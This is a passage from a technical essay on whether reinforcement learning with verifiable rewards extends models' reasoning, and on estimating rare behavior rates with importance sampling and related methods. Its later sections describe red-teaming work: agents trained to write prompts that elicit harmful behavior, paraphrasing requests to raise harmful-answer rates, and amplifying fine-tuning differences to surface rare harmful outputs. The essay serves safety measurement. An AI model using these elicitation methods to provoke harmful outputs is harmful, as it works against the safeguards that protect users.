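Yue and colleagues read the models' answers to check whether the correct ones were guesses. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they took the hardest problems each model had solved, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%. The base model had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first asked the base model for answers without reasoning. They dropped the problems it sometimes got right, but less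 than 5% of the time, because these could be guessed. Of the 18 problems left out of 30, the base model solved seven hard ones. One was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one answer with valid reasoning, compared with four of six for the trained model.

So most of these successes were real, though the AIME numbers are very small. Deciding what counts as valid is also difficult. In the hand-picked solution to the problem about residents, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. Yue and colleagues present the solution as correct, which is defensible because the method is sound, but a strict grader would reject it.

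### The base model catches up

In their main experiments, Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its starting model can't. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7 to 32 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.1-8B with public versions trained by reinforcement learning. They gave both versions the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They drew 128 or 1,024 samples per problem, depending on the benchmark and model.

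The trained models were far ahead on a single attempt. As the number of attempts $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B, two models trained specifically for contest math, started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 but also fell behind their base models.

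Yue and colleagues then compared which problems each model solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which Qwen2.5-7B had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. They took these results, together with the perplexity results discussed earlier, as evidence that the base model bounds what the trained model can do.

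Their own figures are more mixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all six models scored between 96.4% and 97.4% at pass@256 on MATH-500, compared with 96.2% for the base model. On a harder test set, three of the six scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%. Pass@256 fell clearly with longer training. After 450 steps with GRPO, it had dropped to 63.9% on the harder set, while accuracy on a single attempt had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%.

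Guessing could explain part of the crossover in mathematics, because a model that gives more varied final answers has more chances to hit the right one by luck. Reinforcement learning makes final answers less varied. For ProRL, the long-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues found that the entropy of the final answers over 32 attempts, which is zero when all the answers agree, fell from 1.30 to 0.66 after reinforcement learning.

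*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes this objection furthest. It replaces pass@k with a measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and finds gains from RLVR at every $k$. But the reasoning has to be graded, and at large $k$ the grader's errors accumulate just as a judge model's do. The results on code are better evidence against guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on code, although the starting models in those comparisons had already been instruction-tuned or distilled.

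A crossover also doesn't show whether the two models solve a problem by the same method, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* did find some methods only in the trained model's samples. The pass@k results do establish that the base models' success rates on most of these problems were above roughly one in 1,000, and training often made occasional successes regular.

### Questions gained and lost

An average can hide which questions a model has started or stopped solving, so Wu and colleagues compared models question by question in mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual recall. They usually drew 8,192 samples for each math question and 2,048 for each of the others, but fewer for the 14-billion-parameter models and OLMo-2. They counted a question as solved if at least one sample passed.

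| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the reference | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (math only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

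Losses exceed gains in every row. Some gains and losses would occur even if training had changed nothing, because a question that a model answers correctly once in 8,192 tries on average will go unsolved in 37% of samples of that size. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so 48 gains against 175 losses is far too lopsided to be luck. The imbalances for Phi-4 and OLMo-2 are small enough that they could be due to chance.

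The best-known figure from this work is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on a difference of three problems. At 8,192 samples, the reference checkpoint solved 28 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (93.3%), and ProRL-1.5B-v1, an earlier version, solved 25 (83.3%). The other counts imply that ProRL lost three problems and gained none. If each of those three had been equally likely to be a loss or a gain, all three would be losses one time in eight.

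Some of the losses may not concern reasoning. On a sample of SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 26 questions and gained 3. With 2,048 attempts, a model can try many plausible years or names and could guess the right one by chance. GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, could also have made mistakes.

The trained model stayed ahead on a few puzzle tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems used in ProRL's training. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

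| Task | One attempt: reference, ProRL | Largest budget | At that budget: reference, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| boxnet (planning moves of boxes) | 2.4, 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5, 49.2 |
| arc_1d (finding a pattern in a row of digits) | 1.0, 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0, 68.0 |
| Coloring graphs with 20 nodes | 0.0, 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1, 100.0 |

In graph coloring, the reference is close to catching up, and more attempts would probably close the gap. But on boxnet, the gap was wider after 16,384 attempts than after one.

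The exact values at the largest budgets may be unreliable. In graph coloring, the reference rises from 36.6% at 512 attempts to 40.6% at 1,024, then jumps to 76.2% at 2,048. With fixed success rates, each further attempt should add less than the one before, so the second doubling can add at most about twice as much as the first. Noise or a change in the evaluation between budgets might explain the jump.

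Formatting affected these results too. The reference model often wrote fractions, digit sequences or lists in a form that the checker rejected, while ProRL had learned the expected form. Wu and colleagues reworded the prompts and made the checker more tolerant before counting. Without those changes, the trained model's gain would have looked larger. Wu and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining gain may still come from reliable formatting, and part from training helping the model combine steps it could already do separately.

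All of these counts use reference checkpoints that had already had some post-training. ProRL's was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and distillation considerably expands the set of questions a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every $k$. ProRL could therefore have lost the ability to solve many questions that its distilled starting point could solve, and still solve more than the original pretrained model.

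### The case that training extends the model's reach

*ProRL* had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same model, arguing that reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundary when it continues for thousands of steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) repeats that claim and argues that some apparent limits come from drawing too few samples during training. *The Invisible Leash?* has eight authors, six of whom also worked on *BroRL*, so the disagreement is not between two separate groups.

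Training may never sample a rare correct answer. One with a probability of one in 1,000 will appear in 1.6% of groups of 16 samples and about 40% of groups of 512. In a simplified model of a single training step, Liu and colleagues show that rewarding the correct outputs in the sample and penalizing the wrong ones can only help the model answer correctly. Outputs outside the sample may gain or lose probability, but this effect shrinks as the group grows. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that losses concentrate on prompts where the base model's correct answers are too rare to appear reliably in a training group.

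Liu and colleagues took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and continued training it with 512 samples per prompt. Its math score rose from 61.7 to 62.9 in 123 hours, compared with 62.0 in 134 hours with the original 16 samples. This supports the claim that the training method caused the plateau. It doesn't show that the model solved anything previously out of reach, since the average score rose by only about one point and the comparison doesn't include pass@k at large budgets. Yue and colleagues had also increased the number of samples per prompt, from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

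Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, where they followed individual problems through training. Some test problems that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had failed in all of 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, mostly early on. Average pass@256 still fell because more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a falling pass@256 does not prove that a model learned nothing new.

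They attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets one of eight training samples right, its success rate is probably near 1/8, and at that rate its pass@256 is practically 1. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on the answers it gives most often. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A method built on this idea, which puts most of the weight on problems the model seldom solves, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3% and matched or beat the base model on three other benchmarks. Plain reinforcement learning lowered OlympiadBench from 78.5% to 68.7%.

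This is a good reply to the argument from falling averages, but Chen and colleagues go too far when they describe the gained problems as ones "the base model cannot reach at all". A model that fails 256 times could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%. At a rate of 0.2%, it would fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time and would need only a few hundred more attempts to succeed. Chen and colleagues also analyzed sampling noise, but even a gain that is certainly real may be a rise from 0.2% to 5% rather than from zero.

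The strongest reported case of a base model never succeeding involves pictures of mazes. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on mazes with routes of at least five steps and two turns. The base model solved none of them in up to 512 attempts each. After training, the model solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. For a single maze, 512 failures only put the success rate below 0.6%. Pooling failures across mazes bounds the average rate. If there were 100 such mazes, 51,200 failures would put it below 0.006%.

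That is a large change, but its cause is less clear. If an answer is a list of moves in four directions, a five-move route is one of 1,024 possibilities, and random moves would find it within 512 attempts about 39% of the time. A model that scores exactly zero is doing worse than random. It may be making the same mistake every time, such as giving a short route or a malformed answer, and a small amount of training could fix this.

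### Task, budget and threshold

Training length doesn't settle the disagreement. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows what a model can reach and prolonged training then expands it. Chen and colleagues instead saw pass@256 fall from 75.2% to 70.6% between the 5th and 20th pass through their training data, while accuracy on a single attempt hardly moved (37.3% to 37.7%, averaged over two benchmarks). Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on OlympiadBench and found that problems gained fell from 13 to 5 between steps 30 and 300, while problems lost rose from 22 to 61. Any later expansion must depend on the training method or the tasks as well as on training time.

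How much training appears to add depends strongly on the task. Most of the evidence that it adds little comes from school and contest mathematics, which pretraining and distillation had already covered heavily. The clearest gains are on synthetic puzzles and mazes, where the starting model performed poorly.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the budget. On Reasoning Gym's dice problems, ProRL's reference checkpoint solved none within 4 attempts, 48% within 1,024 and all of them within 8,192. ProRL solved 82% within 4. Someone who stopped at 4 attempts would conclude that training had created the ability, and someone who went on to 8,192 would conclude that it had been there all along. (The answers are fractions, so some of the late successes may be guesses.)

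Choosing a sampling budget amounts to choosing the threshold $\epsilon$ from the definition of accessibility. If studies published $c$ and $n$ for every problem, readers could apply the threshold that suited their question, and most of the argument over "new" abilities would become a comparison of rates.

Sampling can't measure a success rate when every sample fails. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million failures on a single problem, or 30 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per answer.

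## Importance sampling from a model that shows the behavior

Estimating the probability by sampling from the base model takes many samples because almost all of them lack the behavior. Importance sampling instead draws from a different model, called the proposal, that shows the behavior often, and weights each sample to correct for the difference between the two models.

Write $q$ for the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term of the behavior probability by $q(y \mid x)$ turns a sum over the base model's outputs into an average over the proposal's:

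$$s_p(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\, \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, B(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[w(y)\, B(x,y)\right], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $w(y)$ is the importance weight. In practice there are four steps.

1. Draw $n$ answers from the proposal.
2. Run the behavior test on each, and count an answer that fails as zero.
3. Score each passing answer under both models by teacher forcing, and compute its weight.
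4. Add up the weights of the passing answers and divide by $n$, the number of all draws.

In the running example, 500 draws from the post-trained model contain about 450 refusals. If the refusals' weights average 0.00022, they add up to about 0.1. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0002, the base model's true rate.

The estimate is unbiased if the proposal gives a positive probability to every passing text that the base model can write. Sampling the proposal with top-p truncation breaks this condition, because the estimate then leaves out every refusal that truncation removes. The proposal's prompt can also include instructions or worked examples before the question, as long as the base model scores the sampled answers after the original prompt alone.

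### Why use the post-trained model?

The best possible proposal is the base model restricted to outputs that pass the test, $p_B(y) = p(y \mid x, B = 1)$. Every weight would then equal $s_p(x)$, so a single draw would give the answer. Sampling from this proposal directly would mean drawing from the base model and discarding every output that fails, which takes the many draws we are trying to avoid.

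The post-trained model is the obvious model to sample from. It shows the behavior often, it normally shares the base model's vocabulary, and many training methods penalize it for moving far from the base model. Scoring its answers under both models also gives the importance weights, $w(y) = e^{-r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the log-ratio from the section on scoring.

None of the studies described below uses a pretrained model as the target and its own post-trained version as the proposal, although others may. The closest work estimates how often a safety-tuned model gives harmful answers. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also learns a proposal, but uses it during reinforcement learning to find a model's low-reward outputs and make them rarer.

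The running example shows how sampling from the post-trained model, the obvious choice, can go wrong. Its typical 60-token refusal has a log-ratio of 22.8, so the weight is about 1 in 8 billion. Since the average weight has to be 0.00022, almost all of the estimate must come from other refusals with much larger weights. One of them might be the blunt nine-token refusal, which has a probability of 0.00005 under the base model. If the post-trained model writes it once in 1,000 answers, its weight is 0.05. A run of 500 draws has a 39% chance of containing it, and each appearance adds 0.0001 to the estimate, nearly half of the true rate.

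### How many draws does it take?

The error depends on how unequal the weights are. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[w(y)^2 B(x,y)\right] - s_p(x)^2\right),$$

and squaring makes the largest weights count most. A related summary is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i B_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(w_i B_i\right)^2},$$

which equals the number of passing draws if all their weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates.

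Suppose the post-trained model refuses 90% of the time and the log weights of its refusals are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If we vary $\sigma$ but keep the refusals' average weight at 0.00022, the true rate is still 0.0002. The variance of one draw, divided by the square of the true rate, is then $e^{\sigma^2}/0.9 - 1$.

| 500 draws from the post-trained model | Spread $\sigma = 1$ | Spread $\sigma = 5$ |
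|---|---|---|
| Median weight of a refusal | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| Typical effective sample size | about 170 | about 2 |
| Typical share of the total from the largest weight | 3% | 60% |
| Typical estimate (the true rate is 0.0002) | 0.0002, with an error of about 6% | below 0.00001 |

With a spread of 1, the method has a 6% error, and plain sampling would need about 1.2 million draws from the base model to match that.

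With a spread of 5, a typical run gives an estimate that is more than 20 times too low. The average over many runs is still correct, but only because an occasional run draws a refusal with a very large weight and overshoots. It would take about 80 billion draws for the standard error to fall to the size of the true rate, and about 100 billion for a typical estimate to reach 95% of the true rate. Plain sampling from the base model would be far better, with an error of about 10% after 500,000 draws.

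The 60-token refusal fits the second case. Its log-ratio is 22.8, close to the average of 20.9 expected with a spread of 5 and far from the 8.9 expected with a spread of 1. A large gap between the log-ratio of typical refusals and the plausible change in the behavior's frequency is therefore a warning that importance sampling from this proposal will fail.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give a general result. To estimate a rare event's probability to within a small relative error, the number of draws needed is roughly

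$$n \approx \exp\left(\mathrm{KL}(p_B \,\|\, q)\right).$$

The divergence is measured from the target, here the base model's own refusals, to the proposal, so it is large if the base model refuses in ways that the proposal seldom does. The proposal's other refusals matter only because they take up probability that could have gone to the base model's wordings.

If the log-ratio of $p_B$ to $q$ typically differs from its mean by $s$ nats, this count can be off by a factor of roughly $e^{s}$ in either direction, or somewhat more. At a spread of 5, the divergence is 12.6 nats and its exponential is about 300,000, but $s$ is also 5, and after 300,000 draws a typical estimate is still less than half the true rate. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, instead study the required sample size using the chi-squared divergence, which corresponds to the variance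 and gives the figure of 80 billion for this example. Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that variance-based counts are often much higher than good performance requires, so the first count is best treated as optimistic and the variance-based count as cautious.

Importance sampling needs more draws for longer answers. If each token contributes independently to the log-weight with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total is 1.5 for 60 tokens, which is manageable. It reaches 5 at 625 tokens and 20 at 10,000 tokens, where the variance formula gives a requirement of about $10^{174}$ draws. Importance sampling over whole reasoning traces is therefore infeasible unless the proposal is almost identical to the base model for most of the text.

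### Refusals that only the base model writes

A spread of 5 is at least detectable, for example from an effective sample size of 2. A worse failure gives no visible sign. Suppose half of the base model's refusals in the running example use wording that post-training has nearly eliminated, perhaps "I don't know how to do that", and the post-trained model writes such refusals only once in 10 million answers. The weights of its other refusals have a spread of about 1.

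A run of 500 draws will almost certainly contain none of the missing refusals. The estimate will then be about 0.0001, which is half the true rate, but the reported error will be only about 6%. About one run in 20,000 will include a missing refusal, whose weight of about 1,000 adds 2 to the estimate and gives a "probability" above 200%. These rare overestimates keep the method unbiased on average, but they don't make a single run reliable.

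The failure is plausible for real models, since LLaMA 1 and its chat version, for instance, worded their refusals very differently.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the usual check, stopping as soon as the estimated variance falls below a fixed tolerance, is unreliable. However badly the proposal fits, the check will probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. The bound in the proof is extremely large, so they also give a practical example. Each draw is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and they use the draws to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The true value is known to be exactly 1. In runs of up to a million draws, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even where the estimate was wrong.

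They suggest looking instead at the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, and accepting the sample only if this share is small, say below 1%. This would catch the spread of 5 but not the missing refusals. They give a counterexample with the same structure, in which the proposal picks uniformly among a large number $N$ of items, while the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Until the sample includes that item, all the weights are equal and the largest share doesn't reveal the problem.

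Sampling the base model a moderate number of times is a better check. In the running example, 50,000 draws from the base model would contain about ten refusals, and one can score each under the post-trained model. If several have weights far larger than any in the importance sample, the proposal is missing part of the behavior. When the behavior is too rare for this, one can test the same proposal on similar prompts where the base model shows it more often, though success there doesn't guarantee success on the original prompt.

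Comparing estimates from several proposals also helps. One option is the base model with URIAL's long prompt in front of the question, which would probably word its refusals more like the unprompted base model than the post-trained model does. If two proposals give clearly different estimates, the higher one is more trustworthy, provided the behavior test is sound. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased, nonnegative estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times the true rate, but no similar bound prevents it from being far too low. Dividing an estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower limit on the base rate.

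That limit assumes that every refusal in the sample is real, and false positives distort the estimate more here than in plain sampling. The post-trained model in the running example complies 10% of the time, and those compliant answers have an average weight of about 10. If the judge mistakes one in 1,000 compliant answers for a refusal, about one run in 20 will contain a false positive, which will typically add about $10/500 = 0.02$ to the estimate, 100 times the true rate. Only a few answers have weights that large, so a person can read them all.

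### Proposals closer to the base model

Mixing some base draws into the proposal puts a ceiling on the weights. For each answer, use the base model with probability $\alpha$ and the post-trained model otherwise, so that

$$q(y \mid x) = \alpha\, p(y \mid x) + (1 - \alpha)\, \pi(y \mid x), \qquad w(y) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, no weight can exceed 2. At a spread of 5, this cuts the number of draws needed for a standard error equal to the true rate from 80 billion to at most 10,000. Plain sampling needs 5,000. Mixing therefore wastes half of the draws in the worst case, and if the post-trained model is a good proposal, it still saves most of the draws that plain sampling would need. Refusals that only the base model writes have to come from the base half of the sample, where they appear no more often than in plain sampling.

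Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at each token. This caps each token's weight at $1/\alpha$, but a $T$-token answer's weight only at $\alpha^{-T}$. For 60 tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, that cap is about $10^{18}$, which is too large to be useful. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the cap is about 22, but the proposal then behaves nearly like the target.

They also hand over from one model to the other partway through an answer. In our setting the post-trained model would write the first $t$ tokens and the base model would finish. The remaining tokens then have the same probability under the proposal and the target, so they cancel out of the weight:

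$$w(y) = \frac{p(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x)}{\pi(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x)}.$$

This method suits refusals, because a model usually settles on refusing early. In the example from the section on prompts, the base model begins one reply in 10,000 with an apology and refuses in 80% of those replies. If the post-trained model opens half of its answers with the same apology, the weight is $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. Out of 500 draws, 250 start with the apology, and the base model turns 200 of them into refusals. These contribute $200 \times 0.0002 / 500 = 0.00008$ to the estimate, which equals the apology's share of the true rate. Differences in how the two models word the rest of a refusal no longer affect the weights. The sample can still miss an opening that only the base model uses.

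A third option is to sample from a model between the two, made by averaging their scores before the softmax. This shrinks the spread of the log-weights but also makes the behavior rarer. For example, a halfway model might refuse 30% of the time with a spread of 2.5. Estimating the base model's refusal rate to within 10% would then take about 170,000 draws, a modest saving over the 500,000 needed with plain sampling.

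*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no proposal. It samples every token from the model being studied, but keeps changing which partial answers get continued. The method starts many answers at once with equal weights. At fixed points during generation, it groups them by how likely they seem to end in the behavior, based on the model's internal activations. It then copies answers in the promising groups and drops some from the crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

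Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers, with a total weight of 0.01, look like the start of a refusal. The method might continue 500 copies of them, each with a weight of 0.00002, and 500 of the other 990, with a total weight of 0.99. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that pass the test. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any grouping of the partial answers, although a poor grouping makes it inefficient. They report that the method is more efficient than plain sampling on several safety tasks.

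The method is useful for base models because it doesn't depend on the post-trained model's wording. The behavior test can also change after sampling. Someone who later decides to count "I don't know how to do that" as a refusal can reuse the same samples, whereas samples from a proposal built for the old definition may contain no such answers.

### A large test on safety-tuned models

The most thorough published experiment is by Angell and colleagues, who estimated how often five instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B) would give a harmful answer. All five had been through safety training, so the experiment tests the estimator but provides no direct evidence about base models.

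The 313 requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 and counted an answer as harmful if a trained judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. They first drew 10,000 answers per request from each target. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 16.6% with greedy decoding to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They then checked importance sampling against the brute-force estimates from these samples.

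The proposals were versions of each target model shifted toward the behavior by an adjustable amount. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers but also moves the proposal further from the target, which makes the weights more unequal. The researchers tried a grid of settings for the shift strength, the token-level mixing and the handover point, and used 10% of the requests to choose one combination per target. They sought the proposal $q$ that minimized $\mathrm{KL}(p_B \,\|\, q)$, the KL divergence from the ideal proposal $p_B$, where $p$ is now the safety-tuned target. They could not sample from $p_B$, so they estimated this criterion by importance sampling too, using a mixture of randomly chosen proposals.

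With 1,000 draws per request, most estimates were close to the brute-force estimates from 10,000 draws. Angell and colleagues report matching brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 draws are enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. For every target, the chosen proposals had lower error than those with other strengths. With 500 draws, importance sampling identified more requests with a non-zero risk than plain sampling did with 1,000.

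They repeated the test on flattery and on made-up facts, with 20 ordinary but leading questions for each, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether each answer showed the trait and was coherent. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

The agreement with brute force is convincing for probabilities of about one in 1,000 and above. Below that, the brute-force figures are too noisy to be a good test of the estimates. A behavior with a probability of $10^{-4}$ appears once in 10,000 draws on average, and a count of one is compatible with any rate from about 3 to 600 in a million. The comparison also excludes requests for which brute force found nothing, so it covers only about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B. Importance sampling would be most useful for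 the excluded requests, but a missed kind of answer would also be hardest to notice there.

Some published estimates are far too low to confirm by direct sampling. The estimate for one request to Phi-4 is $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and it rises to 0.0015 when the request is mildly reworded. Importance sampling can miss harmful answers that the proposal rarely gives, so the first estimate is best read as evidence that the proposal's harmful answers are extremely improbable under Phi-4. Phi-4 might give other kinds of harmful answers much more often.

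The rewording result has better support. The researchers had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. They then sampled 100 answers directly from the target models for a subset of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst paraphrases. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%. The base rate for one prompt may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for another prompt with the same meaning.

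Angell and colleagues also estimated the risk for a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and used those estimates to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

A gain of 10 to 20 times would cut the draws needed for a 10% error in the running example from 500,000 to between 25,000 and 50,000. The gain will probably be smaller when the target is a base model. The proposals in this experiment were small alterations of the target, tuned to stay close to it, while post-training can change the style of a whole answer. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from models that don't write out long reasoning. They note that the same formula covers reasoning models if the weight includes both the reasoning and the answer,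 but the spread of the weights grows with every token.

### The propensity bound

If the weights are too unequal for their average to be reliable, one can average their logarithms instead, which gives only a lower bound on the log-probability. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, calls its version the propensity bound.

With a pass-or-fail test, this is the bound from the section on scoring, which holds for any proposal as well as for the post-trained model. Write $q_B$ for the proposal restricted to answers that pass the test, and $s_q(x)$ for how often the proposal shows the behavior. Then

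$$\log s_p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_B}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right] + \log s_q(x).$$

The two sides are equal only if every passing answer has the same weight. With log-normal weights, the bound is too low by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$.

For the running example, a spread of 1 gives $0.0002 \times e^{-0.5}$, or about 1.2 in 10,000, which is close to the true value. A spread of 5 gives $0.0002 \times e^{-12.5}$, or about 7 in 10 billion.

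The propensity bound can be computed from few draws, because an average of logs doesn't depend on a handful of huge weights. Even at a spread of 5, the 450 refusals determine it to within about 25%. But at that spread the bound is 270,000 times too low. Dividing the ordinary importance-sampling estimate by 20 would typically give a much better lower limit, around 4 in 10 million. Refusals that only the base model writes hardly lower the propensity bound. If half of the base model's refusals are missing from the proposal, the bound falls by a factor of two and remains valid.

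Transluce's own version replaces the pass-or-fail test with a graded score $S(x,y)$. As *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) states it, each answer $y$ drawn from the proposal contributes

$$\lambda S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the score matters. The average of this expression is a lower bound on $\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}]$. If the score is zero for a full match and negative otherwise, this quantity includes partial credit for answers that fail, so it can be larger than the log of the behavior probability. With a score of −1 for every non-refusal and $\lambda = 5$, the non-refusals alone would contribute $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, in the running example, and swamp the true rate of 0.02%. A researcher who wants a base rate should therefore use the pass-or-fail version.

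Transluce instead wanted the bound as a training signal for agents that write prompts to bring out a chosen behavior in a target model. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had trained such agents in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, Schwettmann explains that an agent gets almost no reward to learn from when the behavior is rare. The bound provides a smoother signal because it rises as a prompt makes the proposal's answers more probable under the target, even before the target has produced such an answer itself. According to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page, the agents worked on Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found cases of models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

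### Finding behaviors to test for

Every method so far assumes that someone has already chosen a behavior. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) describe a way to find candidates in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by the interpretability company where they did the work. At each token they compute the scores of a model before and after some stage of training, and sample from

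$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

This gives a model that has moved further in the direction of training, whereas averaging two models' scores gives one between them. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the rate was one in 30.

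Another test followed OLMo 2 1B through RLVR on one harmful request. The checkpoint before RLVR refused in all 50,000 samples, which puts its compliance rate below about 6 in 100,000, but only for the sampling settings used (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95). The finished model complied about once in 100. After 5% of the training, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25.

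Goodfire says that amplification helps detect behaviors but overestimates how common they are, so the amplified rate of one in 25 is not an estimate for any actual checkpoint. A researcher can read the amplified answers, write a test for any interesting behavior, and then estimate the base model's rate separately. The amplified model can also serve as the proposal because its token probabilities are known, but its answers may have very unequal weights.

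Swapping the two models in the formula amplifies what training suppressed. This may be more useful for a base-rate study, because it can reveal ways the base model refuses before one relies on a proposal that no longer refuses in those ways.

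## Estimating over many prompts and beyond the reach of sampling

The estimates so far have mostly been for a single prompt. When the target is the average rate $\bar{s}_p$ over many prompts, the number of prompts tested matters as well as the number of replies.

Suppose the running example's refusal rate of 2 in 10,000 is an average over many requests. The base model might refuse every request at that rate, or it might refuse one request in 4,000 about 80% of the time and never refuse the others. A researcher who samples 100 replies to each of 500 requests will see about ten refusals in the first case. In the second case, there is an 88% chance that the 500 requests include none that the model refuses, in which case all 50,000 replies will comply. If the set includes one such request, it will produce about 80 refusals, and the estimated average will be about eight times the true rate.

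With $m$ randomly drawn prompts and $k$ replies to each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[s_p(x)\right]}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[s_p(x)(1 - s_p(x))\right]}{mk}.$$

More replies per prompt shrink only the second term, so for a fixed number of replies it is best to give each one its own prompt. Single replies to 50,000 different requests would contain about ten refusals whether the refusals are spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few. To find out which, one can sample each of the ten refused requests another 100 times. The model will refuse each request about 80 times if the refusals are concentrated, and almost never if they are spread evenly.

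The highest refusal rate on any prompt is 0.0002 if the refusals are spread evenly and 0.8 if they are concentrated. Finding no refusals on 500 test prompts doesn't rule out the concentrated case, since refusals could still be common on up to 0.6% of all prompts.

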